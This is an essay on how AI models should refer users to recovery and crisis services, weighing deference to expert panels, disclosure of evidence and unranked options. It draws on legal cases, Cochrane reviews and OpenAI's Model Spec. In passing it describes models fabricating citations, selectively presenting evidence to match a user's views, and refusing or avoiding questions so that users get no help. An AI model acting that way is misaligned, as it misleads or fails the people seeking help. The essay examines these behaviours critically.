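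The procedure establishes that experienced people with different points of view think an action is important, but not that it helps. Panellists rated importance, and nobody followed up people who had received the recommended help. Ross and colleagues say that the advice is expert opinion and did not come from an empirical study. Better evidence would be hard to get because, as *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* explains, researchers can't feasibly assign friends and relatives at random to do particular things for a suicidal person.

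Researchers can randomize who receives mental health first aid training. Cochrane's *Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health* (2023) covers 21 trials with 22,604 participants, but only three, with 3,939 participants, gave usable results on people's mental health six to twelve months later. The odds ratio was 0.88, where 1 would mean training made no difference, with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.28. That range includes both a meaningful benefit and a meaningful harm, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very low-certainty. No trial measured whether people used more mental health services over that period, although getting people to services is a large part of what trainees learn to do. The trials also test the guidelines only indirectly, because a trained helper may forget the advice or never meet anyone who needs it, so they leave open whether the advice works.

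### Objections

**Guideline bodies disagree.** Wright, Chalmers and colleagues (2024), in *Redevelopment of mental health first aid guidelines for substance use problems*, surveyed three panels: people with lived experience, people who had supported someone else, and professionals. The people with lived experience wanted helpers to suggest peer support, including support groups. The other two panels typically rejected statements recommending this, so the guidelines left them out. The American guideline for veterans and military personnel does recommend active involvement in group programmes for alcohol use disorder. An assistant that defers to guidelines could therefore recommend Alcoholics Anonymous or not, depending on which guideline it follows.

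Panels in different countries can disagree as well. In a study for Argentina and Chile, *Development of mental health first-aid guidelines for suicide risk*, the professionals agreed that helpers should ask directly about suicidal thoughts. The lived-experience panel accepted that asking doesn't increase the risk but did not fully support doing it. In the English-speaking countries that Ross and colleagues surveyed, both panels thought it important to ask promptly.

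Hardwig concedes that when experts are divided and there is no way to rank them, a layperson must either suspend belief or choose on some admittedly nonrational basis. A defender of deference can reply that many of these conflicts are only apparent. First aid guidelines, for example, are meant for friends, and the veterans' guideline is meant for clinicians. A statement can also miss the 80% mark without most experts opposing it. In the last round of the substance-use study, five of the 24 professionals could keep out a statement that everyone else supported. The assistant should follow the body that addresses the user's situation and, if a conflict remains, fall back on what both sides recommend. This works in many cases, but the common ground may be no more than "see a doctor", which is little help to someone who has asked which group to join.

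**The experts' agreement may not be independent.** Goldman compares some experts to the followers of a guru. If they believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

Suppose a panel endorses 80% of services that work and 40% of those that don't. Its endorsement is twice as likely if a service works, so someone who was 50% confident in a service should become 67% confident once the panel endorses it. If a second panel is equally accurate and judges independently, its endorsement doubles the odds again and raises confidence to 80%. But if the second panel always copies the first, confidence stays at 67%. It also stays there if the second panel copies the first only 70% of the time, provided it is just as likely to copy a mistake as a correct judgment. Goldman calls such a panel a "non-discriminating reflector".

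A second panel's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. This doesn't require the panels to be completely independent. If the second agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, agreement raises the odds that the first is right by half, which takes confidence from about 67% to 75%.

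This objection applies to the first aid guidelines in several ways. Both panels rated statements drawn mostly from the same websites, which may have borrowed from one another. Panellists saw the group's ratings before voting again. They could propose new actions, but in the suicide study they mostly used the comment boxes to explain their ratings. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* raises the related concern that a single school of thought may dominate a panel, and that the search for consensus may leave too little room for new findings.

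A defender can reply that the professionals' and advocates' endorsement rates already had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match, in the first round, before panellists had seen one another's ratings. The two panels also disagreed over particular statements, which suggests that neither was simply following the other. This is a fair answer to the worry about copying between panels, but errors that both panels picked up from the same source would also produce a high correlation.

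The objection applies even more strongly to the main alternative, which is relying on the model's own judgment. A model's tendency to recommend AA may come from many repetitions of a few original judgments in its training text, and agreement between models trained on similar text adds little evidence. Members of a guideline panel can at least draw on experience with their own patients or recovery.

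**Institutions have an interest in what they recommend.** Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert's opinion if the expert is biased, protecting colleagues or giving in to pressure from others in the field. MHFA uses the guidelines in its own courses, and some of the guidelines' authors work for MHFA Australia. After the Cochrane review appeared, one of them, Claire Kelly, said on the organization's behalf that the effects of a first aid conversation are deeply personal and hard to measure (Mental Health First Aid Australia, 2023). *Mental health first aid training works*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, warned that doubts about the training could mislead the public and lead fewer people to take it. Several of the guidelines' authors work at that university.

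Kelly may be right that measurement is difficult, and an interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false. As precautions, the researchers in the substance-use study let MHFA instructors make up at most half of any panel and published the ratings for every statement. The better remedy is to give more weight to bodies that don't run the service. Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, argues that laypeople can and should examine how experts reached a consensus, and an assistant can do that before it defers. But Goldman notes that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect, and looking up who funded whom won't reveal it.

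**Consensus lags behind evidence.** The Australian portal that listed the suicide guidelines required them to be no more than five years old, but the researchers revised them after six. Kingston, Jorm and colleagues produced the original guidelines on alcohol in *Helping someone with problem drinking* (2009), and the replacement came out in 2024. Until then, an assistant that followed the original guidelines would have missed the newer material on reducing harm for people who keep drinking.

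Many striking early results don't hold up, so an assistant that revised its advice after every new trial would often be wrong. In this case, the new panels reconsidered 127 statements from the earlier alcohol and drug guidelines and endorsed 117 of them again. This shows expert opinion was stable, but it doesn't show that the advice was right. Waiting for new guidelines is hardest to defend when the new evidence concerns serious harm, since people may be hurt before the panel next meets. A sensible policy of deference would let an assistant act on a credible safety warning immediately.

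### Believing a panel and repeating its advice

Hardwig's argument is about what to believe, and an assistant could accept all of it and still say more than the standard referral. If a panel recommends a group but rates the evidence as low in certainty, an assistant that trusts the panel should accept both judgments. When someone asks whether the group works, the assistant should say that experts recommend it on weak evidence. Replying "yes, it's proven" would contradict the panel.

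An assistant might have doubts about a crisis line and still give a suicidal person its number, because a panel has judged it the best immediate step and there is no time for a discussion. It can do this honestly, since "You can call or text 988 now" and "many doctors suggest trying an AA meeting" are true whatever the research shows about effectiveness. But "AA is the most effective treatment" is a claim about results, and a panel's recommendation alone can't support it.

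Premises 1 to 3 therefore don't justify leaving out the doubts. The case for leaving them out depends on premise 5, so it depends on whether the person is in a state to use the information. Defenders of the deference view also have to answer the informed consent argument that people are entitled to know about doubts and risks before they choose a treatment.

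## The case for presenting the evidence

Before operating, a surgeon has to tell the patient about the serious risks and the alternatives. The main argument for the evidence view rests on this requirement, called informed consent. If people are entitled to such facts before they choose a treatment, an assistant that recommends AA may owe them more than the group's name.

### The Montgomery case

The leading British judgment on what doctors must tell patients is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes and is just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and run a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this risk. McLellan thought a grave injury to the baby was very unlikely,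 and she testified that if she warned diabetic patients, they would all ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in their interests. During the birth the baby's shoulders stuck, and he went short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes before McLellan could free him. He has cerebral palsy, which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim. They asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion accepted McLellan's decision not to warn her, and some expert witnesses did accept it. The courts also gave weight to the fact that Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size but had not asked about specific risks.

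The UK Supreme Court reversed the decision. It reasoned that assessing a treatment's risks takes medical expertise, but deciding whether to tell the patient about them does not, because the patient's choice may depend on things outside medicine. Similarly, an assistant may have good reason to defer to a panel on how well AA works, but no reason to let the panel decide whether users hear about its doubts.

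Under the judgment, doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part of this test comes from an Australian case in which a treatment endangered the sight in a patient's only seeing eye, so the risk meant far more to her than it would to most people.

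The court added that a percentage alone cannot settle whether a risk is material. Materiality also depends on how the harm would affect the person's life, what they hope to gain and what alternatives they have. A 1-in-500 chance of nerve damage to the baby's arm matters more when a caesarean would almost eliminate it than when every alternative is worse.

### Whether the duty reaches an assistant

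The judgment doesn't show that an assistant has a legal duty to present evidence. It concerns negligence by doctors, and although the UK Supreme Court called it relevant to other healthcare providers, a chatbot that suggests a support group isn't treating anyone and is not obviously a healthcare provider. Doctors need consent because treatment interferes with a person's body. An AA meeting involves no such interference, and a visitor who dislikes it can leave.

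The moral argument applies better to AI assistants. The court reasoned that the doctor's duty corresponds to the patient's right to decide which risks to take, and people have that right whoever is advising them. In practice, the assistant's position is also more demanding than a family doctor's. A family doctor who refers someone for surgery can leave much of the explaining to the surgeon, who must go through the risks before operating. The volunteers who run an AA meeting have no such duty and may know little about the medicines a doctor could prescribe instead, so the assistant may be the last adviser the person consults who has read any of the research.

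Since a support group is much less dangerous than a difficult birth, fewer facts about it will be material. For the person who has tried to stop drinking three times this year, the danger of stopping suddenly is material, and so is the fact that medicines are a reasonable alternative. Most people would not care whether the trials tested AA itself or twelve-step facilitation unless they asked how strong the research was. The second part of the test takes individual circumstances into account, so AA's talk of a higher power becomes material if the person has mentioned leaving a strict church.

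A more serious difficulty is that Montgomery was about a risk of injury, whereas most doubts about AA are about whether it helps. The judgment does cover benefits to some extent, since the court wanted patients to understand the "anticipated benefits" of a treatment as well as its risks, and to be treated as adults who know that medicine is "uncertain of success". Failure can also do harm, because someone who spends six months on a group that doesn't suit them loses time they could have spent trying something else, and may conclude that they are beyond help. Still, these harms are smaller and less certain than a baby's brain injury, so the argument from consent is weaker for doubtful benefits than for real dangers.

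### Misleading without a false sentence

A separate argument is based on honesty and would apply even if assistants had no duties like a doctor's. Suppose a friend who works in construction tells you to hire a builder, and you later learn she knew that two surveyors disagreed about whether his roofs leak. Everything she told you was true, but you took her advice to mean she knew his work was sound, and she could see that you would. An assistant that answers "try AA" may mislead in the same way when its training data includes years of argument over the trials.

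The honesty argument is strong when people are comparing treatments but weak when they need an address or phone number. If someone asks what works best for a drinking problem and the assistant names only AA, they will reasonably infer that research favours AA. If they ask where the nearest meeting is, an address implies almost nothing about research. The same is true of a crisis number given to someone in danger.

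OpenAI has adopted a rule much like this one. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to lie by omission by deliberately withholding "information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". It also told them to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit about it when the stakes are high. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that a model should be polite without telling white lies that go against the user's interest. Telling a discouraged newcomer that AA works for everyone who sticks with it would be such a lie.

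Other parts of the 2025 text favour deference. In conversations about mental health, OpenAI wanted models to avoid "recommending specific treatments or medication" and to offer factual resources or referrals. A model might therefore treat AA as a referral and a medicine for alcohol problems as a treatment, and tell the user only about AA. It could avoid this by telling the user that such medicines exist and that a doctor can advise on them.

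The same document includes a sample answer to an American user who says they might kill themselves. The answer gives the 988 number and describes the support as "confidential". It doesn't discuss research, which seems right in an emergency. The word "confidential" is harder to defend, because a caller could take it to mean that nobody will send the police, but crisis lines sometimes arrange involuntary rescue.

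OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a new structure built around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A defender of deference can point to a third value, care, which includes following relevant professional norms.

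*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage from the Spec that bears closely on referrals. OpenAI wants the model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information" and to help the user reflect, without treating the model's prediction as the user's decision. By this standard, an assistant that expects a doubt to change someone's choice has a reason to mention it. McLellan also expected that doubts would change her patients' choices, but she took this as a reason not to mention them.

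One developer has committed itself to these rules, but that does not prove the evidence view is correct. The rules are also defaults. Under the October 2025 version, a company that built a recovery app on OpenAI's models could override the honesty default with an explicit instruction.

### Presenting a study well

An assistant can mention research and still leave people worse informed than before. For example, this would be a bad summary of the Norwegian study of self-help groups whose title claims "high effectiveness": "Research shows that self-help groups are highly effective after addiction treatment. Among people who keep going, 81% stay clean."

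The 81% figure comes from the study, but the summary leaves out the comparison, so the reader can't tell how people who stopped attending fared. The summary may also lead the reader to think that the groups caused that result.

A better version would read, "In a Norwegian study of 114 people who joined self-help groups after addiction treatment, about eight in ten of those still attending two years later had been abstinent for the previous six months, compared with about one in four of those who had stopped. This is weak evidence that the groups caused the difference, because people who relapse may stop attending, and the study doesn't show how the groups would work for someone who hasn't had treatment."

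This version includes the comparison, the size of the difference in numbers most people can picture, who was studied, how far to trust the result, and one thing the study leaves unknown. That last item is easy to forget, and someone who has never seen a doctor about their drinking may not realize that a study of people leaving treatment might not apply to them.

The person may want a shorter summary. An assistant could say, "People who kept going did much better than people who stopped, but that may be partly because those who relapse stop going." This keeps the most important doubt. The assistant would also usually do better to start with a review of randomized trials, such as Cochrane's review of 12-step programmes, than with a single study of this kind.

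An assistant can present the evidence and still make a recommendation. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them to set out the options, including no treatment. They may then recommend one, but must not press the patient to accept it. The UK Supreme Court drew on this guidance, and thought McLellan should have told Montgomery about both kinds of delivery and explained why she preferred one. An assistant can say that AA is worth trying first because it is free and has a meeting tonight, while acknowledging that researchers disagree about how much it helps.

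### Invented and selective evidence

Language models sometimes produce references to papers that don't exist, with plausible authors and titles, and a person looking for help is unlikely to check them. Even an assistant that cites only real studies can mislead by choosing among them. If researchers run 20 trials of an ineffective group, and each trial has a 2.5% chance of producing a statistically significant favourable result by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will produce such a result. An assistant that cites only that trial will make the group look effective.

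The user's attitude can influence which evidence an assistant presents. The assistant may describe mostly AA's failures to someone who calls it a cult and mostly its successes to someone whose father got sober there. OpenAI told its models in 2025 that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not vary with how the user phrases it, but a model can break this rule without stating anything false.

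The case for presenting the evidence depends on how well the assistant can check its sources. It should look up a recent review, read it, and report the overall finding and the main criticism. If it can't look anything up, it should stay general. "Researchers disagree about how well this works compared with counselling" is much harder to get wrong than a figure recalled from memory. Deference carries a similar risk, since a model can invent a guideline or a helpline number as easily as a trial. But a short referral contains fewer claims than a summary of research, so the model has fewer chances to make something up.

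Numbers can also make weak evidence look exact. A reader who learns that 30% of people in a trial became abstinent may think of 30% as their own chance, although the trial may have enrolled people with very different lives. Rounding helps. In a sample question about Ice Age extinctions, OpenAI accepted "100-150 species" as an answer and marked "127 species" as a violation. An assistant can likewise round a treatment result to "roughly one in three" and add that the figure comes from a small trial. Leaving numbers out is not safer, since one reader may take "effective" to mean that nearly everyone recovers and another that a few more people do than without treatment.

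### Distress and discouragement

Critics of the evidence view, like supporters of the deference view, worry that people in an emergency can't weigh research. The UK Supreme Court allows doctors to withhold a risk if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, and doctors need not discuss risks when treatment is urgent and the patient can't make a decision. The court also warned that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information".

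But a person can be upset and still able to decide. McLellan chose not to arrange another scan at 38 weeks because Montgomery was growing anxious about the baby's size. The court later treated that anxiety as one more sign that she needed to know about the risk. Someone frightened of failing again may ask a chatbot whether AA really works because the answer matters so much to them. An assistant can judge a person's state only from their messages, so it will sometimes overwhelm someone in crisis or patronize someone who is only sad.

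The other worry is that people will hear a doubt as advice not to seek help. Someone who already wants to stay at home can use "Studies disagree about AA" as an excuse. McLellan defended her silence in a similar way, saying that she expected the information to change her patients' choices. The court held that doctors may not use the exception for harmful disclosures to stop patients from making choices the doctors dislike.

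The comparison with McLellan is unfair to the critics in one respect. Her patients would have chosen another safe way to give birth, but a discouraged drinker may get no treatment at all. Suppose that AA and a medicine each raise a person's chance of being sober in a year from 20% to 30%. If mentioning the doubts leads ten people to stay at home who would otherwise have gone to AA, on average one fewer person will be sober. If it leads ten people who would never have gone to AA to get the medicine from a doctor, on average one more will be sober. Which effect is larger depends on how people react to stated uncertainty, which experiments could test.

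The assistant's wording probably matters too. "It isn't clear that AA works better than counselling, but either is a reasonable place to start" presents the doubt as a reason to choose between two kinds of help. "There is no proof that AA works" misstates the evidence and offers no alternative.

Some defenders of the evidence view would favour disclosure even if it left slightly fewer people sober. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly about practical objections to its rule, such as the lack of time in consultations and the risk of more lawsuits. It answered each objection, then gave a more fundamental reply, that "respect for the dignity of patients requires no less". People who judge a referral only by its results will not accept this, and no experiment on how users react could settle that part of the disagreement.

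### Disclosure in stages

An assistant can address much of both worries by giving the next step first and the evidence later, when the person asks or the danger has passed. It would give someone who may kill themselves tonight the crisis number, ask whether they are safe, and leave out the research. Its first answer to the person who has tried three times to stop drinking might advise talking to a doctor before stopping suddenly, explain how to find a meeting, and mention that doctors can also prescribe medicines. It could then say that researchers disagree about how well these options work and offer to go through the findings. People who don't want the details can ignore the offer, as the court allowed patients to decline a discussion of risks.

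OpenAI recommended a similar order in 2025 for the side effects of a model's advice and actions. If there are many details, the model should summarize the key points first and provide more on request.

The first answer has to mention that the effectiveness is disputed, because people can't ask about a doubt they have never heard of. Offering to answer questions isn't enough. McLellan testified that she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically. The first answer also has to include facts that affect the person's first step, because a warning about seizures comes too late for someone who has already stopped drinking.

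Involuntary rescue is the hardest case for this approach. The possibility matters to anyone deciding whether to call, especially someone who says they are afraid of the police, but mentioning it could keep a person from calling when they most need to. If the person raises the fear, the assistant should answer truthfully and help them think of someone else who could stay with them. If they haven't raised it, the case for not mentioning it depends on whether the warning itself would do serious harm. The assistant can't assume that it would just because the person might then decide not to call.

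Disclosure in stages is a large concession to the deference view. In an emergency, the two views lead to nearly the same first message, and the number in it comes from institutional consensus. Many people will also leave the conversation before the second stage, so they will mostly learn the standard referral. The remaining dispute is whether, outside emergencies, the first answer should admit that experts disagree, at the risk of putting some people off.

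## The case for offering options without ranking them

An assistant that follows the deference view or the evidence view can still tell someone which service to try first. On the options view, it should avoid doing so when competent people disagree about the services, or when the right choice depends on what the person values. It should instead list several acceptable services without favoring any, explain what each requires of its users, and let the person choose.

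For the person who has tried three times this year to stop drinking, the answer would still begin with the danger of stopping suddenly. It might then describe AA as a free fellowship whose members aim to give up alcohol completely by working through twelve steps, several of which mention God. It would describe SMART Recovery as a free secular group that teaches techniques for handling urges. It would add that a doctor can prescribe medicines, which may have side effects, and that counselling usually means regular sessions and may cost money. It would explain how to find each option but would not say which is best.

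One argument for leaving options unranked is that a ranking would often be a guess. If researchers who have read the same trials can't agree on an order, an assistant that ranks the options is adding its own opinion, and may steer a large number of people toward the same choice.

The other argument, which would hold even if the trials were clear, is that people want different things from treatment. In *Kerr v. Farrey* (1996), Judge Diane Wood quoted the twelve steps of Narcotics Anonymous (NA), a fellowship for drug users modelled on AA. Members admit that they are powerless over their addiction, make a "searching and fearless moral inventory" of themselves, confess their wrongs to God and to another person, and make amends to the people they have harmed. Some people long for exactly this and others would hate it, so a trial that estimates how many members stay sober can't settle whether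 sobriety on those terms is worth it to a particular person. OpenAI's current Model Spec lends this argument some support by valuing human agency.

### Three meanings of neutrality

Supporters of the options view want the assistant to be neutral between the services, but neutrality can mean several things. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political philosopher Alan Patten discusses how a state should treat its citizens' different ideas of a good life, such as religious and secular ones. He distinguishes neutrality of intention, neutrality of effect, and neutrality of treatment, which concerns a policy itself rather than the intention behind it or its effects.

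A state's intentions are neutral if it isn't trying to make one way of life more successful and doesn't justify its policy by judging one way of life to be better. Patten objects that this test is too easy to pass. Legislators might establish an official church only because they expect it to increase citizens' respect for the government. Their intention would be neutral, but most people would say they had favoured a religion. Similarly, a developer could have its assistant name only AA because AA has the most meetings. The developer would have no religious motive, but an atheist would still receive only a religious option. Intentions are also hard to assess when a referral comes from a model's training text and nobody chose it.

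A policy is neutral in its effects if, compared with some baseline, it makes no way of life more successful than its rivals, or if other policies make up the difference. Almost no policy passes this test. Patten points out that even basic freedoms disadvantage boring and unpopular ways of life, because they let people leave.

A list of recovery groups fails for a similar reason. In a town with 30 AA meetings a week and one SMART Recovery meeting, on Tuesday afternoons, an assistant that describes the two groups in equal detail will probably still send most people to AA, because few of them are free then. To send equal numbers to each group, it would have to talk people out of going to AA, which no supporter of the options view wants.

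Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which requires the state's policies to accommodate rival ways of life equally. He compares a philanthropist who gives two projects the same amount of money with one who gives whatever amounts would make them equally successful. In another example, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. It treats softball and cricket equally, even if the town has too few cricketers for a game.

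An assistant passes this test if it gives the same kind of information about each group, such as its cost, goal, beliefs and how to find a meeting. It fails if it gives local meeting times for AA but only names SMART Recovery. This meaning suits the options view best, because an assistant can control what it writes but not how many meetings a town has.

However, equal treatment is harder to measure in words than in money. A reader who has seen AA meetings in films may need one sentence about AA and four about SMART Recovery. An assistant that aims to inform readers equally well about both groups will therefore write more about the less familiar one.

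Patten bases neutrality on the value of giving everyone a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions, and he accepts that other considerations sometimes outweigh it. He also thinks the state owes no neutrality to ways of life that are hostile to other people's self-determination. An assistant could likewise leave out a group that pressures its members to cut off their families, and it could stop presenting the options as equals when someone might have a seizure tonight. Patten adds that fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. A company whose assistant advises a billion people is neither a government nor an ordinary individual, so it is unclear how much of his argument applies to it.

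### The judgments behind a list

Even an unranked list requires someone to decide which services are acceptable. AA and SMART Recovery are easy cases, but the decision is harder for smaller secular groups such as LifeRing, groups for people who want to cut down, and residential programmes that cost thousands of dollars. The assistant could include only services that guidelines endorse, which relies on institutional consensus, or only those with good trial results, which relies on the evidence. Offering options without ranking them therefore can't replace the other two approaches, because the assistant needs one of them to draw up the list.

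The order of the options also matters, because some people will try whichever comes first. If one reader in 20 does so, then out of a million readers, 50,000 will try the first service only because it was listed first. Alphabetical order would put Alcoholics Anonymous ahead of nearly everything else. A random order would spread the advantage, but two friends who compared answers might wonder why theirs differed.

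Wording can also favour one side. People who defend AA against the charge of being religious often call it spiritual instead. New York's highest court examined AA's main texts in *Griffin v. Coughlin* (1996) and rejected this defence, finding that five of the twelve steps name or refer to God. AA's literature allows newcomers to treat the group itself as their higher power, but also predicts that doubters "would presently love God and call Him by name". An assistant that writes "spiritual, not religious" takes AA's side. It would be fairer to say that the steps refer to God and prayer, that AA lets members understand God in their own way, and that some people find this unacceptable.

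Finally, whoever writes the list has to assume a goal. A list of groups that all require abstinence offers nothing to a woman who wants to drink less without stopping, even if it looks balanced. The assistant can ask what she wants, or state each service's goal so she can see which ones fit.

Every extra option also makes the answer longer. Someone who is ashamed, tired and on their fourth attempt may close the app if it lists nine services with a paragraph about each. Three or four are probably enough, but the assistant has to decide which to leave out.

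### How researchers and companies approach neutrality

Work on neutrality in AI has mostly concerned politics. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, because a moderate opinion is still a political position and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from text and ratings from people with biases, and because their answers vary, a model that is neutral on average can be biased in a particular conversation.

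If an assistant declines to name any recovery groups, most people will presumably turn to the one they have already heard of, which is usually AA.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should try to approximate neutrality, and propose eight techniques for doing so. Some apply to a single answer, others to a model's general behaviour, and one to all the AI systems in use. Their examples are political, but the table below applies the techniques to a user's question about which recovery group to join.

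| Technique | What it would mean here | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to discuss recovery groups. | The person gets no help. |
| Avoidance | It explains what a recovery group is but names none. | The person still doesn't know where to go. |
| Reasonable pluralism | It describes every reasonable option. | The answer is long, and weak options can look as good as strong ones. |
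| Output transparency | It recommends AA and admits that this is a disputed judgment. | The recommendation may sway people despite the label. |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same answer. | It ignores personal facts that matter, such as religious belief. |
| Reflective neutrality | It adopts the person's own leaning, for or against AA. | It may strengthen a prejudice. |
| System transparency | The developer publishes which groups its model tends to favour. | People who know about a bias can still be influenced by it. |
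| Neutrality through diversity | Different assistants favour different groups. | People who ask several assistants get contradictory advice. |

Offering options without ranking them is a form of reasonable pluralism, a term Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls. They note that Rawls left "reasonable" vague, and an assistant faces the same problem when it decides which services are acceptable to list. Neutrality through a diversity of models is a long way off for referrals, because Flathers and colleagues found that models from eight developers recommended largely the same therapies.

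Fisher and colleagues also tested how models behave, using their own judgment of which technique suited each kind of question. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, which the researchers considered appropriate. They wanted direct answers to statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7% of the time. The exact figures don't matter much, because developers have since replaced both models and the researchers had GPT-4o itself classify the answers. But the results show that a model can give several viewpoints on questions that don't call for them.

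OpenAI and Anthropic both published methods for measuring political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five questions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
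- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero.

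The test reflects the Model Spec, which makes objectivity the default but leaves the user in control. A user can therefore ask for only the case against AA and get it. If the user asks an open question, the assistant should cover more than one side.

Anthropic tests a model for political bias by comparing its answers to opposing requests. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then to argue that it weakens healthcare. The model scores lower if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the method also scores how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no consensus on how to define or measure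 political bias.

The choice of grader affects the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, it sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one was polite and neutral in tone but had not done what the user asked.

A developer could adapt this method by asking an assistant to explain why AA might suit someone, then why SMART Recovery might, and comparing the answers. This would expose a model that describes AA warmly and in detail but SMART Recovery briefly and flatly. It would not show whether either answer was true, so a model that praised an effective medicine and a useless supplement with equal enthusiasm would get a perfect score.

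### Questions with factual answers

Methods designed for political opinion suit questions about a person's values, such as whether to join a group that prays, much better than factual questions, such as whether AA keeps more people sober than CBT. The question about AA has an answer, even if researchers haven't yet established it with certainty.

An assistant shouldn't alter its facts to please the user, mock one group's members or describe one service in loaded language. But it should give each side equal space only when the sides have roughly equal support. Treating unequal claims as equal is called false balance, or "both-sidesism". Fisher and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of reasonable pluralism because it can mislead people about which viewpoints are credible.

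False balance in a list of treatments can harm people. Suppose large, consistent trials show that 40% of people offered treatment A are abstinent after a year, compared with 25% of those offered treatment B. An assistant presents both to 1,000 people without mentioning this difference, and half choose each treatment. About 325 will be abstinent a year later. If the assistant had reported the difference and 800 people had chosen A, about 370 would have been abstinent. The even list left people free to choose, but it omitted a fact that many of them would have wanted.

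A confident ranking can be misleading if it rests on one small trial. An unranked list is more accurate in that case, provided the assistant adds that nobody knows which option works better. Without that caveat, readers can easily assume that the options work equally well.

One service may also have much more research behind it than another. Researchers have studied AA far more than SMART Recovery, for instance, so an even-handed description of the two should mention that difference without treating it as evidence against SMART Recovery's methods.

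Users' sense of whether an answer is fair is a poor guide on these questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors measured political slant in AI models by asking users what they perceived. They found that a small change to the prompt could make many models take a more neutral stance that more users trusted. Perception is a sensible thing to measure in politics, but someone choosing a treatment may trust an even list because they don't know that one of the options has failed in every good trial.

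Offering options without ranking them is therefore most convincing when the choice depends on personal values or unsettled facts. If the evidence clearly favours one option, the assistant should say so in the list. It can still leave the decision to the person, who may reasonably prefer a less effective treatment that they can afford or would actually attend.

People will often ask the assistant which option it would pick, and repeating the list would avoid the question. The assistant could instead ask someone who wants help with drinking whether they mind talk of God, whether they want to stop or cut down, and when they are free, and then suggest the service that fits their answers. This is a recommendation, but it depends more on the person's priorities than on the assistant's. Experiments can test whether people also do better in the treatment they prefer.

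In an emergency, there is little reason to offer a list of options or discuss the research, because comparing five crisis lines, for example, would only delay the call.

### Court rulings on compelled attendance

American courts have ruled on a harsher version of this problem, because prisons and parole officers have often sent people to AA or NA and penalized those who refused. The rulings rest on the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which bars the government from establishing a religion and therefore from forcing anyone to take part in one.

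In *Griffin v. Coughlin*, a New York prison required an atheist or agnostic prisoner to attend its only addiction programme, which was built around AA's steps, to keep his place in a family visiting programme. New York's highest court ruled that the prison couldn't impose this condition, but said the state could keep its system of incentives and penalties if it "offered a secular alternative to the A.A. component".

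*Kerr v. Farrey*, decided the same year, concerned a Wisconsin prison where Narcotics Anonymous was the only drug programme. Prisoners who stayed away risked a higher security rating and a worse chance of parole. The warden argued that they had to observe the meetings but not participate. The court nevertheless found that the state had unlawfully coerced them. It asked whether the state had acted, whether its action was coercive, and whether the object of the coercion was religious.

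In *Inouye v. Kemna* (Berzon, 2007), the court applied the same three questions to a Buddhist parolee in Hawaii. Before Ricky Inouye's release, his lawyer wrote to the parole authority that Inouye would accept drug treatment but not a religious programme, and enclosed the Kerr decision. His parole officer later ordered him into a programme that required AA or NA meetings. Inouye refused, and he lost his parole partly for that reason. The court held that the law had been so clear by 2001 that the officer could not claim the immunity officials usually have for reasonable mistakes.

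These rulings didn't depend on doubts about whether AA works. Levine referred to its "proven effectiveness", and Berzon cited some data suggesting that the programmes had helped many people, while noting that their confidentiality makes them hard to test. A person can be entitled to refuse even an effective service on grounds of conscience. This supports including a secular option even if AA produces the best results.

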